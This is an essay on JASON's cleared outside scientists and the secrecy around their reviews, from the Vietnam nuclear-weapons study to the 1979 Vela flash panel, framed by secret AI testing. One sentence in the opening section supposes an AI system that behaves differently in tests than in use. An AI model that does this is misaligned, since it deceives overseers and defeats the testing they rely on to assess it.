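# Cleared outside scientists as a link between secret AI projects and the public: the JASON record

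## What cleared scientific advisers do and how secrecy binds them

A cleared adviser is a scientist outside government who holds a security clearance and may read secret material to review it for an agency. In the United States the best-known cleared advisers belong to JASON, a group of academic scientists that has reviewed weapons, sensors, intelligence claims and other government work since 1960. Agencies pay for such reviews because they want the opinion of people who did not build what they are reviewing. Some reviews also lead to an unclassified summary, which may be the only account of a secret programme by someone outside it that the public can read.

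Such accounts are most clearly needed when a secret project produces a safety finding. A weapons laboratory might learn how fast a component decays, or a government team might learn that an AI system behaves differently in tests than in use. Legislators, scientists working openly on the same problem, and the people at risk could all use the result. But the measurements that would persuade them might also help an adversary, so the project cannot publish its evidence.

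AI testing in the United States already has this problem. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, granted that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, and that academic researchers will have no way to learn where the threshold lies or how consistently officials apply it. A government that secretly built artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work) would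 face the same difficulty across a whole programme.

JASON is the longest-running American attempt to put independent scientists inside such programmes. Its members are mostly university professors, and a steering committee of members chooses new ones. According to *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, an entry in SNAC's archival directory, 30 to 40 scientists work each summer in La Jolla, California. The group may have been larger in the past. The journalist Ann Finkbeiner interviewed 36 members for a history of JASON and estimated that they were about half of the membership, according to Aftergood (2006), in *The Secret History of the JASONs*. The summer session runs from mid-June to early August, and Steven Koonin, speaking for the group in Physics Today's *JASON back in business with new defense contract*, put the number of studies for one session at about 15. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit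 company that works for the government, manages the group and its contract.

Estimates of how much of JASON's work is secret differ. Koonin put it at about 50 per cent, and the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, a public collection of the group's studies, likewise describes about half of the reports as unclassified. Nature's *JASON past present and future* (2017) put the classified share at between half and three-quarters. Aftergood called the publications "mostly classified" in 2006, and the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) described a majority as "classified or otherwise restricted from public release". The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. The Federation's 2020 majority includes unclassified reports withheld by the sponsor (the agency that requests and pays for the study), but Koonin's 50 per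 cent does not.

### Certifying and translating

A cleared adviser can serve outsiders in two ways, by certifying findings and by translating them. Certifying means stating publicly that a finding holds, based on evidence the public cannot see. Translating means restating a secret finding so that outsiders can use or test it without the secret details.

A short letter of November 2019 contains both an assurance and a warning. JASON wrote it for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains nuclear weapons, and the NNSA (2020) later sent it to the Senate. The letter was about whether radioactive decay spoils the pit, the plutonium core of a warhead's first stage, over the decades. JASON certified that current assessments of aging "do not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". Outside readers have to take this on trust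 because the performance margins behind it are secret. JASON also warned that the computer codes behind the assessments might not be valid for old pits.

The same letter described part of the problem as ordinary materials science. JASON listed the properties of aged plutonium that affect a weapon's yield, including compressibility, strength and entropy at the pressures and densities that occur in a weapon, and recommended that the laboratories measure them in both naturally and artificially aged samples. A physicist without a clearance can read that list, judge whether it is the right one and propose a better experiment. But JASON gave no thresholds in the public text, so the physicist cannot tell how large a change would matter and therefore cannot check the verdict.

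### The rules on secret information

Most American secrecy rests on presidential order. Nuclear weapons information, which is governed by statute, is the most notable exception, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute).

For everything else, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels based on the harm officials could reasonably expect from disclosure. "Confidential" means damage to national security, "Secret" means serious damage and "Top Secret" means exceptionally grave damage. Only officials with specific delegated authority may first classify information, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage. The order forbids them to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, or to classify basic research with no clear bearing on national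 security.

Cleared advisers do not make original classification decisions. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified material must keep its original classification and carry its markings into the new document. A JASON member who thinks a Secret number is harmless must therefore still mark it Secret until an official with the proper authority agrees. Nearly all classification is derivative in this way. For 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, Harper cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. Facts that are individually unclassified can also become classified when a public summary combines them, if together they reveal an association that meets the standard for secrecy.

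Nuclear information is subject to stricter rules. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Information that fits this definition is restricted without any official having to decide that it is, and on its face the definition covers even a calculation that an adviser does alone with pencil and paper. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the government can remove data from the category only if it determines that publication carries no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Congress adopted such strict rules, according to the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, because nuclear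 weapons seemed so uniquely destructive that slowing their spread required extraordinary measures.

The executive order allows a person to see classified information only after an agency has found that person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a "need to know" the particular information. The finding of eligibility is commonly called a clearance, and it is not enough on its own. A physicist cleared for Top Secret material on warheads has no right to read about satellites, or even about a warhead outside the study at hand. Special access programmes restrict access further, and under the order the number of people admitted to them is meant to be "reasonably small". Because the sponsor decides what the reviewers need to know, the party under review has a large say in what evidence they see before issuing a certificate.

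The nondisclosure agreement can also require the adviser to submit later writing for prepublication review, in which officials check it for secrets before anyone else may read it. Under the executive order, a cleared person who thinks an agency has wrongly classified a document may challenge the marking, with protection from retribution, an impartial reviewer and an appeal to a panel of several agencies. That procedure does not cover texts submitted for prepublication review, so a scientist who gets an article back with paragraphs struck out must look for a remedy elsewhere.

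### From the question to the release

The 2019 pit study shows how these rules work in sequence. The Senate committee responsible for energy spending directed the NNSA to contract with JASON to assess research on plutonium aging. The request was too broad for one summer, so the NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a letter report first and do a longer study afterwards if necessary.

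A statement of work then set JASON three questions: whether the science was good enough to support estimates of pit lifetime, whether the laboratories had followed the recommendations of its 2006 study, and which precautions made sense besides making new pits. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories whose research was under review, briefed the panel. JASON wrote that the laboratories had presented their programme "briefly", that the plan "seemed sensible", and that a detailed assessment would require additional information and technical details. Such a statement is useful in a public summary because it shows outsiders the limits of what JASON is vouching for.

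JASON delivered its answer in two parts, a three-page unclassified letter and an appendix marked Secret and Restricted Data. Under the executive order, agencies must, whenever practicable, put a small amount of secret matter into a classified addendum or prepare a version at the lowest possible level of classification. All the formal findings and recommendations went into the secret appendix, but JASON still criticised the sponsor's programme in the letter, writing that studies of plutonium aging "have not been sufficiently prioritized over the past decade".

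The letter is dated 23 November 2019. The NNSA sent it to the Senate more than four months later, on 6 April 2020, along with responses from the two laboratories and a covering note agreeing with the findings. The sponsor thus decided when the public version came out and what accompanied it. Some sponsors commit to openness at the start. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the National Science Foundation asked JASON in 2019 for an unclassified report on research security that the academic community could discuss widely. Most sponsors with secrets to protect have less reason to make that commitment.

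### Why "unclassified" does not mean "public"

An unclassified document contains nothing that the classification rules protect, but agencies still have several ways to refuse to release it to people outside the government.

Markings other than classification also determine who can read a report. One is the distribution statement, a lettered notice on the cover of a technical report. JASON's 2019 letter on plutonium aging carries Statement A, which approves it for public release without limit. JASON's later study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), has "Executive Summary (Unclassified)" in its title but carries Statement D, which restricts the text to the NNSA and its contractors on the ground of "critical technology". Another marking is "controlled unclassified information", or CUI, for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The Defense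 Science Board (DSB), the Pentagon's committee of technical advisers, uses both markings. In its *DSB Reports*, only holders of a government identity card can open documents marked CUI or with Statements B, C or D. For one 2024 study of commercial space systems, the DSB lists a classified briefing, a CUI briefing and an unclassified report, and the public can open only the report.

A person who meets such a barrier can file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to federal records, subject to listed exemptions. The fifth exemption, (b)(5), matters most for advisory reports. It protects internal deliberation by exempting memoranda within and between agencies that a private party could not obtain in a lawsuit against the agency. When Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists asked the US Department of Agriculture for a 2016 JASON report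 on estimating crop production, USDA (2019) withheld all 133 pages. The department reasoned that the report contained advice on a policy decision not yet made when it was written, and that a report by outside consultants can count as an "intra-agency" record when the agency asked for it. It also argued that disclosure might inhibit frank exchange among officials and confuse the public about the department's position.

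That argument does not depend on secrets. The executive order's ban on classifying a document to prevent embarrassment does not apply, because the department never classified the report, and exemption (b)(5) does not require the agency to show any damage to national security. The report eventually came out and is now in the Federation's collection. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) disclosed that the NNSA had fully redacted the plutonium summary in July 2026 in response to another request. The NNSA cited the same exemption, but released the text the following month.

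A Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request can lead the government to classify a previously unclassified document. The Federation of American Scientists lists a 2018 JASON report on satellite performance, written for the National Reconnaissance Office, the agency that runs US spy satellites. The report was originally unclassified and for official use only, but the government classified it in response to a FOIA request. The executive order on classification permits this if the information meets the usual standard and a senior official personally takes part in the decision.

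### A contractor's panel

JASON's legal form explains both its independence and some of this fragility. Many government panels, including the Defense Science Board, come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which covers committees that an agency sets up or runs to get advice. These committees must have a charter and a fairly balanced membership. They must also announce their meetings and hold them in public unless there is a recognised reason to close them, such as classified subject matter.

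JASON works under a contract, and *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) quotes an official on how the arrangement operated until that year. MITRE held a five-year umbrella agreement with the Office of the Secretary of Defense, but the agreement did not itself fund any studies. An agency that wanted a study placed a task order under it, in effect a small separate contract, so bodies as different as the Central Intelligence Agency and the Census Bureau could use the same panel. Legally, the agency buys a study from a company and does not appoint a committee, so it has no seats to fill and JASON's members can keep choosing one another. The Federation of American Scientists saw this as the group's main value, because no administration can tilt a study by appointing its allies. According to Nature, the Pentagon picks its other scientific advisers itself, often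 from the defence industry, while the National Academy of Sciences, which also elects its own members, prefers unclassified work and can take years over a report.

The drawbacks are that JASON owes the public none of the openness that the Act requires of a committee, and that it has no charter to protect it if the umbrella contract lapses. The law also treats the group as inside or outside the government, depending on which makes disclosure harder. Under the rules on open meetings, its members count as a contractor's personnel and are therefore outside the government. Under exemption (b)(5), USDA treated their report as an internal record of the department, even though it described them as "private sector individuals" under contract.

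## 1958 to 1973: how JASON was set up and what it did in the Vietnam War

JASON grew out of Project 137, a 1958 summer study that introduced academic physicists to military problems. The physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern organised it the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The study led to a proposal for a permanent defence research institute, but Wheeler and another participant, Marvin Goldberger, declined to take it on. In December 1959 Goldberger and four colleagues met at Los Alamos and instead set up a recurring summer study, which university physicists could join without leaving their posts. About 20 of them, mostly theorists, started work in January 1960, according to Nature. Goldberger's wife, Mildred, disliked the Pentagon's name for the group, Project Sunrise, and suggested naming it after Jason, the hero of the Greek myth.

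Several features of this design were meant to keep the group independent. Members choose their new colleagues and can stay as long as they like, unless JASON's own management asks them to leave. By contrast, agencies set up the panels most like JASON and help choose their members, who usually rotate out after a few years. An agency cannot remove JASON members whose advice it dislikes, although it can stop paying the group, as one did in 2002 after JASON refused its three nominees. Members keep their university jobs, so they do not depend on JASON for a living. Nature put the fee at $850 a day in 2004 and estimated that members could earn ten times that by consulting for industry.

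JASON can also turn work down. *An Insider's Account*, by Seymour Deitchman, describes how JASON chose its work in 1966, when he was on the staff of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a Pentagon-contracted research centre. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research, set aside a block of money for JASON each year. Officials briefed the members during the academic year, and the members chose which problems to spend about six weeks on in the summer. The Pentagon had to authorise the briefings, but Deitchman knew of no topic that it had refused. So JASON could study a question that no agency had asked, which is harder under the later system of separate task orders.

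IDA managed the contract and gave JASON administrative and technical support. SRI, a research institute in California, took over in the early 1970s, and MITRE later replaced SRI.

### The 1967 report on nuclear weapons in Vietnam

By 1966 some American military planners were talking casually about using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Deitchman often heard that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass, through which North Vietnam sent supplies into Laos. Ordinary bombs rarely hit the road, and repair crews quickly mended it when they did. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, the physicist Freeman Dyson said JASON's study of the idea began at a cocktail party, where he and three other members heard General Maxwell Taylor, an adviser to President Johnson, remark that it might be fun to drop a nuclear weapon now and then to see how the other side responded.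 Steven Weinberg, in *What is JASON?*, remembered only a rumour that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing the idea. Deitchman thought Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, might have raised the question, but agreed that the members had wanted to study it anyway.

Dyson and Weinberg wrote the report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, with Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, and IDA published it as a secret document in March 1967. The report examines what would happen if the United States used nuclear weapons on military targets in the war zone, first if the enemy could not reply in kind and then if it could. The four scientists left out attacks on the civilian economies of North Vietnam and China because they wanted to keep to technical analysis and avoid political and moral judgements. The study took three man-months, and they called almost all of their conclusions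 tentative.

They went through the possible targets one type at a time, comparing what a weapon would destroy with how easily American forces could find the target and how quickly the enemy could recover. Troops were poor targets. In war games that the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC) had played for the Army, a nuclear strike caused about 100 casualties on average, but those games involved soldiers fighting a large conventional battle, while the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong moved in small groups under forest cover. American forces were also short of targets they could locate, a problem that bigger bombs would not solve. In one Army exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over targets such as tank companies and artillery batteries and found none of them.

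Airfields were better targets. North Vietnam had ten still in service, and nuclear weapons could quickly close them all. The weapons could also destroy bridges, though the authors thought a new conventional guided bomb might do almost as well.

The planners had been interested in forest trails as targets. A few hundred large weapons could block every pass and trail out of North Vietnam by knocking down trees. But, as the paper noted, "a tree can only be blown down once", and the fallen trunks would shelter people from later explosions. The paper assumed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, a guess based only on one foot seeming too little and a hundred too much. At that rate, 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day, and the paper predicted that they would reopen a substantial fraction of the trails within a month or two.

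Radioactive fallout was another possible way to close the routes. The authors imagined spreading fallout evenly over a strip of land and calculated the radiation dose, in rem, that a man would receive while walking across it:

dose = 60,000 × Y / (L × V × T^1.2)

Here Y is the fission yield in megatons, L the length of the front in miles, V the man's speed in miles per hour and T the number of days since the explosions. The formula leaves out the depth of the strip, because a deeper strip spreads the fallout more thinly but takes longer to cross. According to the paper, a man could take 40 rem twice without noticeable effects. To give that dose to someone walking at three miles per hour two weeks after the explosions, the United States would have to explode one megaton for every 20 miles of front and repeat the bombardment every two weeks. A 100-mile barrier would take 130 megatons a year.

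The wind would carry much of that fallout away from the strip. The paper estimated that people living 200 miles away would receive about 30 rem for every two weeks the wind blew towards them, or about 400 rem over a year if it blew that way half the time. A barrier strong enough to stop soldiers on foot would therefore threaten the lives of civilians for 200 miles on either side.

Nuclear weapons had looked far more useful in war games at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. In one game, 208 weapons killed 140,000 soldiers in 30 days. Dyson and colleagues concluded that RAND's estimates were probably ten times too high, mainly because its players had not let the enemy adapt. RAND had assumed that 310,000 men would march through mountain passes within a few days, but the North Vietnamese army was moving in small groups over months. Dyson's group also thought all the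 games were too short. They expected a longer game to end in stalemate, with the enemy in the forest and each new strike achieving less. A nuclear version of the existing air campaign against supply routes would use about 3,000 weapons a year, and porters and bicycles would still get through.

American forces, on the other hand, were excellent targets. They were concentrated in 14 bases containing about 70 target areas, each about two miles across and packed with men, vehicles and stores. A coordinated attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons would "essentially" annihilate American fighting capability in Vietnam. Guerrillas might carry suitable weapons down the Ho Chi Minh Trail in pieces and fire them from mortars. Even one explosion at each of three barracks areas might kill 5,000 Americans, about as many as were then dying in the war each year. The United States could protect its bases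 with shelters for about a tenth of what the bases had cost, but building them would warn the enemy that the United States expected nuclear war.

"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" concluded that nuclear weapons would give the United States no decisive advantage if only the United States used them, and that using them would do the country great harm if the enemy responded with its own. The second conclusion depends on the Soviet Union supplying the enemy's weapons, since China had too few for more than sporadic attacks. Dyson and his colleagues gave reasons why Soviet leaders might feel obliged to respond, but did not claim to know whether they would. They also warned that guerrillas elsewhere might follow the example, and that the political effects of American first use "would be uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

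### What the authors expected and whether anyone listened

Weinberg later admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning", but maintained that the analysis had been done honestly. He opposed using nuclear weapons on ethical grounds, and would not have helped write the report if he had expected the analysis to favour their use. He and his co-authors left ethics out because they thought it would make readers doubt their impartiality.

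His admission makes the scientists' reputations a weaker reason to trust the report. A sponsor who read that four eminent scientists had found no military case for nuclear weapons had no way to know that at least one of them would not have joined a study likely to find one. But readers did not have to rely only on the scientists' judgement, because the report included their assumptions and calculations and marked their guesses. An official at RAND could have challenged the trail-clearing rate or run a longer game. The fallout calculation came largely from a published government handbook, so a physicist without a clearance could have checked it too if the report had not been secret.

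It is unclear whether the report changed anything. Deitchman heard the authors brief the rest of JASON in the summer of 1966. When he returned to a Pentagon job that autumn, he heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and he inferred that McNamara had read the findings and dropped the subject. Gordon MacDonald, an IDA vice-president and JASON member, later said that the report had strongly affected McNamara and Johnson.

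Other recollections give less support. Deitchman attended JASON's meeting with McNamara but remembered no discussion of nuclear weapons there, since McNamara said he had read the report and asked mainly about other work. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research director until about that time, did not recall a briefing and was sure he would have remembered one. Harold Lewis, who chaired JASON, called the nuclear study no big deal. Weinberg never learned whether the study had any effect, or even whether anyone had seriously planned to use the weapons.

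The subject also came back in February 1968, when the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the commander in the Pacific to look at nuclear options for relieving the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, President Nixon's staff were willing during his first year in office to reconsider using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*, argued that a taboo against using nuclear weapons had developed in international politics. Such a taboo could have restrained officials who had never heard of JASON's study. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the report gave Pentagon opponents of nuclear use a better argument.

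Keeping the report secret harmed Dyson and Weinberg outside the Pentagon. JASON's list of titles was not classified, so people could learn that the two had written about tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, but not that they had advised against using them. Dyson said that physicists in France and Italy saw the title and assumed that the report supported using the weapons. Weinberg could not correct them while the text remained secret.

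The report stayed secret for 35 years. According to the Nautilus Institute's *FOIA Discovery & How Nautilus Got the Story*, one of its researchers came across the title in a Pentagon database and filed a FOIA request in 1984. The institute filed again in 1988 and revived the request in 1999. The Pentagon released the report in 2002 but withheld some passages on weapons, military plans and foreign relations.

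### The electronic barrier

McNamara was more interested in another product of JASON's work in the summer of 1966, a plan to block the supply routes into South Vietnam with a belt of sensors and small mines. Aircraft would attack whatever the sensors detected. Many JASON members doubted that bombing North Vietnam was achieving anything, and they hoped a barrier would give the government a reason to reduce the bombing.

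Dyson denied in his 1998 interview that the barrier was really a JASON project. He attributed it to "JASON East", a group in Massachusetts that included more senior figures and had only borrowed JASON's name and administration. Deitchman, however, remembered working out the basic scheme in an afternoon at a girls' school in Massachusetts with five JASON members, among them Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall. He then spent most of JASON's main summer session, in Santa Barbara, helping to write the detailed design. Both men were speaking more than 30 years later, but Deitchman had worked on the barrier himself and could name the people involved. Dyson may have been right that others in Massachusetts played a large part, but JASON members did help to design the barrier.

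In September 1966 McNamara met some of the designers on Cape Cod and decided to go ahead with the barrier. According to Deitchman, they had told McNamara it had about a one in twenty chance of success. The military later used some of the sensors around Khe Sanh, where Deitchman believed they did much to end the siege by showing the artillery where to fire. He was not a neutral judge, and helping to defend a base is a smaller achievement than closing a supply route.

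A third study that summer examined the bombing and the wider strategy of wearing the enemy down. JASON found the figures on enemy casualties and infiltration too uncertain to show whether the strategy was working. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary who heard the results before McNamara did, was unhappy with them. As Deitchman remembered it, McNaughton complained that the scientists had failed to prove that he had a winning strategy, and did not take the finding as a reason to rethink it.

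### Protests and resignations

The public learned about the barrier study from the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that newspapers began to publish in 1971. Protesters then targeted JASON members, including some who had opposed the war. Dyson recalled physical harassment, especially at Columbia University, and named Sidney Drell and Murray Gell-Mann among those harassed. Someone burned down MacDonald's garage, and protesters called the physicist Richard Garwin a "baby killer".

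The war had already divided the group. Weinberg remembered that some members saw it as a military problem they could help solve, others thought winning was the best way to end it, and he and others wanted nothing to do with it. Several members resigned. Dyson spoke most with one of them, the astrophysicist Edwin Salpeter, who objected more to any association with a government he thought was doing such bad things than to the barrier itself. Dyson agreed when the interviewer suggested that Weinberg and Francis Low had also left.

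Dyson stayed. He had worked for the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command during the Second World War, and concluded from this that "the worse it was the more I needed to talk to them". He respected those who left, but thought his own resignation would only have strengthened the case of people who blamed JASON for the war.

### Confidential advice and public dissent

Dyson and Salpeter disagreed about a question that the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel took up in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a book about scientists who advised the government and scientists who publicly opposed it. Defenders of confidential advice held that officials listen only to advisers who keep their confidence. They argued that an official who expects to read an adviser's doubts in a newspaper will stop asking for them or consult someone more agreeable, so a scientist who speaks out loses years of influence for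 a day of attention.

Critics replied that the adviser's silence is useful to the official. An agency can tell Congress that distinguished scientists have reviewed a programme without disclosing that they advised against it, and the public will assume they approved. The barrier shows how this can happen without deception. JASON's involvement made the project look scientifically sound, while the designers' estimate of a one in twenty chance stayed private.

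Garwin tested the argument in practice. In 1969 he chaired a panel that reviewed the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner designed to fly faster than sound, for the Nixon White House. The panel recommended that the government withdraw its support, but the administration kept the report confidential and went on asking Congress for money. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the aircraft, warning that it would make as much noise on take-off as 50 jumbo jets. He relied on public information and did not disclose what the panel had written.

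Congress ended the funding in March 1971. The White House released the panel's report that August, after environmentalists sued for it under FOIA. The report showed that the panel had privately reached the conclusion that Garwin defended in public. His testimony was only one of many influences on the vote, since the project already had strong opponents in Congress. But it meant that, before voting, legislators heard from the scientist who had led the government's own review.

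The defenders of confidentiality were partly right that public dissent could lose scientists their role as government advisers. In 1973 Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee, which he appointed and on which Garwin had served. Many scientists blamed the public dissent of some of its members. Garwin nevertheless remained in JASON for decades, since Nixon had no say over who belonged to it.

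Garwin's solution works only when an adviser can make the case from public evidence. The supersonic transport was a civilian aircraft, and engineers outside the government could estimate its noise and costs. A JASON member who thought in 1967 that the barrier would fail could not have testified in the same way, because the design and the infiltration figures were secret.

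## 1979 to 1990: cleared panels on the Vela flash and on warhead safety

Richard Garwin faced the problem of secret evidence again in 1979, when the White House asked him and seven other scientists whether someone had secretly tested a nuclear weapon. In 1990 another JASON member, Sidney Drell, led a review for Congress of whether American nuclear weapons could accidentally explode or scatter plutonium. Neither review was a JASON study, but both panels had to judge classified evidence and then tell the public something about it. The White House panel's conclusion spared the administration a diplomatic crisis, but government analysts soon disputed it. Drell's panel told Congress that the departments in charge of the weapons had left known hazards in place for years.

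### Two flashes from one explosion

The United States launched its Vela satellites between 1963 and 1970 to watch for above-ground nuclear tests, which a 1963 treaty had banned. On 22 September 1979, two light sensors on one of them, Vela 6911, recorded a double flash somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

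Almost nothing except a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives such a signal. Wright and De Geer explained the mechanism in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* in 2017. Within a microsecond the materials of the bomb reach about ten million degrees, and their X-rays heat the surrounding air into a fireball. The light brightens at first because the fireball's surface is growing, then dims as cooling outweighs the growth. Meanwhile the shock front around the fireball has become opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the front expands and cools further, it turns transparent again, light escapes from the interior, and the sensors record a second peak. This peak lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. A natural process might match the brightness or the timing, but not both.

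The timing also indicates the size of the explosion. In the 1979 signal, the light was dimmest after 5 milliseconds and peaked again after 53, which suggests a yield of one or two kilotons, roughly a tenth that of the Hiroshima bomb.

### From "2 to 1" to "probably not"

The CIA was the first to ask outside scientists for an opinion. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) contains a State Department synopsis of what Garwin, Harold Agnew and Stephen Lukasik told the agency in October 1979. The three found the signals "consistent with detection of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere", although the two sensors agreed less well than usual. About a week later, Garwin wrote that he would bet 2 to 1 on an explosion. He also suggested that a larger group of sceptical experts check whether a combination of other events could have produced the same record.

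In late October Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight, including Garwin. Its chairman was Jack Ruina, a friend of Press and an electrical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had once run the Pentagon's long-range research agency. Press confined the panel to the technical question of whether the signal had a natural cause or was a false alarm.

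The panel relied mainly on the disagreement between the sensors. One was more sensitive than the other, but each reading on one should have matched a fixed reading on the other. If they read 20 and 10 at one moment, the second should have read 10 whenever the first read 20. The panel plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for 12 earlier nuclear explosions and for the 1979 flash. The flash's first pulse followed the same curve as the explosions, but its second pulse followed a different one. A distant source should affect both sensors alike, but an object a few metres away might not, because the sensors were about 30 centimetres apart and had slightly different fields of view at close range.

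The panel therefore looked for something near the satellite. The Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred unexplained signals, which analysts called the "zoo". Ruina and his colleagues suggested that a small meteoroid had hit Vela 6911 and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. A few fast particles would have produced the short first pulse, and a slower cloud would have produced the long second one. They did not develop a detailed model of this.

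In May 1980 the panel reported that it could not calculate the likelihood of a nuclear explosion, but that the signal "was probably not from a nuclear explosion". Panel members described this verdict differently. Wolfgang Panofsky later called it a "scotch verdict", meaning that an explosion was not proven. An unnamed member told the journal *Science* in 1980 that the panel had started at 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and finished at 4 to 1 against. An official might be more likely to keep investigating after hearing "not proven" than after hearing 4 to 1 against.

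Despite the review's secrecy, several members disputed a press report in January 1980 that the panel had ruled out almost every explanation except a nuclear test, according to Hershberg in *Panel Still Considering Alternatives To Nuclear Blast Off S. Africa Coast*. They said they were still investigating natural causes.

### The political stake and the dissent

The obvious suspects were South Africa and Israel. Burr and Cohen argued that confirmation of an Israeli test could have unravelled the peace treaty that Egypt and Israel had signed six months before the flash. Carter would also have had to decide whether to impose sanctions on Israel. Leonard Weiss, who worked for Senator John Glenn, recalled a senior State Department official warning him that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a nuclear test.

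The government began using the panel's work before the panel had finished. On 12 January 1980 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent American diplomats in South Africa the panel's interim conclusion that it could not tell whether the flash was nuclear, along with instructions to resume talks on South Africa's nuclear programme.

This does not show that Press or Ruina steered the result. Garwin had proposed a sceptical review before Press appointed the panel, and that January Press urged colleagues to allow for the possibility that new data would confirm an explosion. In February Ruina passed on information from an Israeli contact that pointed to an Israeli test, though officials regarded the information as speculative. But Burr and Cohen could not establish when or why Garwin, the panel's best-documented member, changed his mind, so an outsider cannot tell which evidence persuaded him.

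Many government analysts, including scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and the Naval Research Laboratory, rejected the meteoroid explanation. In June 1980 Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a "white wash, due to political considerations". He relied especially on underwater sound recordings, which the Naval Research Laboratory had only recently analysed and the panel had not fully seen. Varona said that the recordings contained signals that were unique to nuclear explosions at sea and came from shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, south of South Africa. Berman, who was research director of the Naval Research Laboratory, recalled in *The VELA Incident* (2019) that Press had called him to the White House and briefed him on the flash, which suggests that the White House had itself sought the Navy's help.

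The doubts of Carter's own panel do not seem to have persuaded him. On 27 February 1980 he wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a nuclear device at sea.

The White House released an unclassified version of the panel's report in the summer of 1980, but the dissenting studies stayed secret, so the public could read only one side of the dispute. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the agencies never reached a consensus or issued a public statement, and the panel's finding became the semi-official White House position. The National Security Archive (2006) posted several of the other studies 26 years later. The government had completely blacked out one of them, a report by the CIA director's Nuclear Intelligence Panel.

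### How the panel's reasoning has held up

Once those studies were public, people outside the government could check the panel's reasoning. Christopher Wright, a physicist in Australia, and Lars-Erik De Geer, a retired Swedish defence scientist, found that the panel's public report did not mention a memory fault in Vela 6911. The fault had caused the satellite to lose the second half of every recording from July 1972 to March 1978. The satellite had therefore not captured a complete nuclear flash on both sensors for seven years before the event, and the panel was comparing an old satellite's readings with those of a much younger one.

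Wright and De Geer also questioned how the panel had treated background light. The sensors normally cancelled out sunlight reflected from the Earth, but stopped once a flash triggered them. As the satellite turned, the changing sunlight then added to the recorded signal. The effect usually became noticeable after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel cut off its comparison curves where the effect began. In tests after the 1979 flash, however, the background sometimes started to rise after 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. An early rise on the more sensitive sensor could have distorted the second pulse of a real explosion. The panel had judged stray light an unlikely cause, but gave no detailed reason.

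The meteoroid explanation also has problems. Solar panels covered 24 of the satellite's 26 sides, and only the six next to the sensors could have thrown debris promptly into view. Most of the material from an impact on a solar panel flies straight out from the surface, away from the sensors. The rest comes off as hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious reason they would produce two separate pulses. Several groups had modelled the flash as a small explosion at the surface with a large mass around the device, as there might be on a barge. Those models explained why the first pulse rose more slowly than in other tests, though they left out some effects of the surrounding material.

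One of Wright and De Geer's arguments contains an error. They used a sample of 83 zoo events, of which 39 were about as faint as the 1979 flash or fainter and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If brightness and duration are independent, the chance that a zoo event has both properties is

(39/83) × (3/83) ≈ 0.017

which is about one in 59. Wright and De Geer wrote that such an event should occur once in 5,000. At one in 59, a sample of 83 would contain one or two by chance, so faintness and length alone do not make the 1979 flash remarkable. The shape of the first pulse is much better evidence, because no zoo event had produced matching, explosion-like first pulses on both sensors. Any reader can find the mistake, since the figures are in the published paper. The panel's critics had to wait until 2006 to learn about the satellite's memory.

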